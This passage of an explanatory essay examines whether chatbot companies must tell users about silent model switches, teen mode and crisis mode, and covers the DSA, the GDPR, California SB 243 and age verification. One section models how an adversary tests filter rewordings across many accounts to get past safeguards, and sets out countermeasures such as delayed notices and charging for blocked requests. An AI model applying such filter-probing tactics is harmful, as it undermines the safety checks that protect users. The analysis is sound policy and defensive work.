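OpenAI doesn't appear to have made the same promise for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI changed the safety router on 3 October 2025 to send these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, unless the user had picked a reasoning model. ChatGPT would continue to name the active model "when asked". Later entries in those notes, up to August 2026, announce no label for this kind of routing, and neither do the *ChatGPT release notes* from 21 September to 30 October.

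ChatGPT has sometimes labelled model substitutions, and OpenAI could have added a label without announcing it. The user post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* describes a "GPT-5 used" label that appeared after emotional or creative prompts. The evidence suggests that some users have seen a general model label, but that OpenAI has not committed to telling people when safety routing occurs.

A label also has to be accurate. In summer 2026, subscribers in the forum discussion *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* complained that they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro but the metadata listed GPT-5.5 mini. The app still showed the Pro model and didn't warn them that they had reached a limit. One user reported a similar mismatch with GPT-5.6 Sol, where even the label on individual replies showed the wrong model.

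Without a notice, one of these users tried new accounts, a different payment card, other devices and other networks, and spent $500 on subscriptions in a month. Someone who was apparently OpenAI staff later replied in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that the company may limit access because of account activity, but declined to give details of the checks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists possible reasons for such limits, including suspicious logins and possible breaches of its terms, but says only that users "may" receive a notification.

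These subscribers could read a list of possible reasons but couldn't tell whether any applied to them. OpenAI could have kept its checks secret and still told them on the first day that it had limited their accounts. They would then have had less reason to buy another subscription.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to requiring a notice at the time of a switch. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. It applies when a company hides or demotes a user's content, or suspends an account or part of the service, because the user's content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The company must explain the restriction by the date it takes effect. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible and include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule applied and the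 ways to appeal. The company doesn't have to publish its classifier.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used Article 17 against X. In October 2023, X made his account harder to find in searches without telling him. It later said its systems for detecting child sexual exploitation had flagged one of his posts by mistake. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X's replies to his questions had been too vague to satisfy Article 17. In a separate judgment under EU data protection law, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision. X argued that the details were trade secrets, but the court found that X hadn't substantiated this.

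The judgment probably wouldn't help Dana much. A chatbot that stores conversations and files may count as a hosting service, but teen mode doesn't hide anything Dana has written, and OpenAI applies it because of her predicted age, not because her messages break a rule. Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, which can trigger crisis mode, doesn't normally breach its terms either. On a plain reading, Article 17 therefore requires no notice of either switch. A user would have a better case if a company withdrew part of the service because their messages had broken its terms.

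The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with decisions about people, so it fits age prediction better. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone, including by profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. When the company collects the data, it must disclose that it makes these decisions, and it must explain the logic if the person asks. Neither duty requires the company to tell the user when the switch happens.

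It is also uncertain whether teen mode affects users significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The Amsterdam court accepted that X's restriction did, partly because Mekić used the account for work. Dana would have a weaker argument about her love scenes than someone who had lost a tool they needed for work. Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, she can ask OpenAI for a copy of her personal data, which should include the age category stored for her account.

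The GDPR protects the secrecy of the trigger less than companies might like. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, though not necessarily to the algorithm. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Dana could similarly learn that her account would have stayed in adult mode if she had used it at other hours, which she would otherwise try to discover with a minimal pair. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

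California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, at least every three hours they must also remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human.

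An operator could comply with SB 243 and still switch modes silently. The user sees the help, and anyone can read that the procedure exists. But the law doesn't require the operator to say that another model has replied or that software has classified the user as a minor, or to publish the exact trigger.

### Whether a notice helps people who are probing

A notice on every flagged message lets someone probing the system see exactly which attempts failed. The notice helps them less when the reply already reveals the mode. Suppose crisis mode puts a helpline number in 95% of replies, the baseline does so in 10%, and half of the messages are flagged. A person who goes by the helpline alone will identify the mode correctly 92.5% of the time, and a notice raises that to 100%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. If a mode instead weakens computer code so subtly that the person can identify it only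 55% of the time, the notice adds 45 points.

Companies can reduce this feedback by changing when they tell people:

| Notice | What a prober learns | What a wrongly flagged user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, on each flagged reply | The result of every attempt | Retry, report the mistake or use another tool at once |
| Delayed summary | How many attempts failed, but not which | Complain, perhaps after relying on a weakened answer |
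| Account-level, when the mode starts | One result for weeks of activity | Appeal before losing much use of the service |

Each of the earlier adversary's rewordings has a 5% chance of getting past a filter. With immediate notices, the adversary could send 20 versions in an hour and see which ones worked. If a daily summary reported only that the filter had caught 19 of the 20, they would have to work out which one had passed. They could get a separate result for each version by sending one a day, and would succeed after 20 days on average. With 20 accounts, they could run the same 20 tests in a single day, so a delay mainly hinders people who won't set up extra accounts.

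The delay can do more harm to a wrongly flagged user. An engineer who receives a weakened answer in the morning may have built something based on it before the summary arrives. If a restriction lasts a week, a notice at the end of the week comes too late for an appeal to be useful.

OpenAI uses both immediate and account-level measures for developers who access its models directly. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily cut off access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a developer's organization gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can restrict one person, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organization. The developer's requests then return an error that identifies the cybersecurity policy, and anyone who needs access back before the seven-day restriction ends can appeal.

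OpenAI also blocks individual requests from organizations whose data it doesn't retain, and may return the same error immediately. Someone probing the safeguard learns less from a threshold than from an error on every request, but only because the safeguard lets some suspicious requests through before it acts. Those requests may already have produced something useful.

Companies can also charge for failed attempts. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude responds, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. A researcher who triggers the filter once by mistake will pay for one blocked request, while someone who has to try 20 versions will pay for about 19.

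OpenAI tells users more when they request child sexual abuse material. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes an immediate warning that ends the conversation, sometimes followed by an account suspension. The user then receives an email with the reason, the length of the suspension and a link for appeals. A user who keeps trying may lose the account.

Neither penalty would be acceptable for crisis mode, because both would punish people for mentioning suicide. Anthropic's crisis banner limits feedback more gently, by making anyone testing which words trigger it wait about two hours between results.

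Teen mode doesn't need that compromise, because account-level notices give little feedback to people probing the system. OpenAI can tell Dana as soon as her age category changes, so she can start her appeal that day.

### Correcting a mistake without knowing its cause

Dana can show that she is 23 without knowing why the software classified her as under 18, so a company can correct its mistake and still keep the trigger secret. OpenAI sends her to Persona, which checks her selfie or identity document, deletes it within seven days, and gives OpenAI only her date of birth or an age estimate. Google accepts a credit card or an identity document, with other methods in some regions. Meta uses identity documents or a facial age estimate from an outside company, Yoti, when someone tries to change their stated age from under 18 to over 18.

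To correct an error she didn't make, Dana has to show her face or her documents to another company. OpenAI lets adults verify their age at any time if an updated prediction moved them into teen mode, but other accounts may not have the option. A fault in the mobile app has also shown the verification button to people who couldn't use it. An adult who opened a new account and was put in teen mode could know what had happened and still be unable to change it.

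No document can prove that someone isn't in distress, so crisis mode needs a different kind of correction. Suppose a novelist writes an overdose scene and ChatGPT starts replying as though the novelist were in danger. A notice could say that the scene prompted the change, without revealing the classifier's rule, and offer a way to return to the usual model. The helpline number could stay on the screen in case the classifier was right.

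If the change came from a safety summary, however, the cause might be a conversation from the week before. A notice that mentioned only the scene would be wrong, and the novelist could keep rewriting the scene without changing the replies. OpenAI would have to say that an earlier chat contributed and give the novelist a way to correct the summary.
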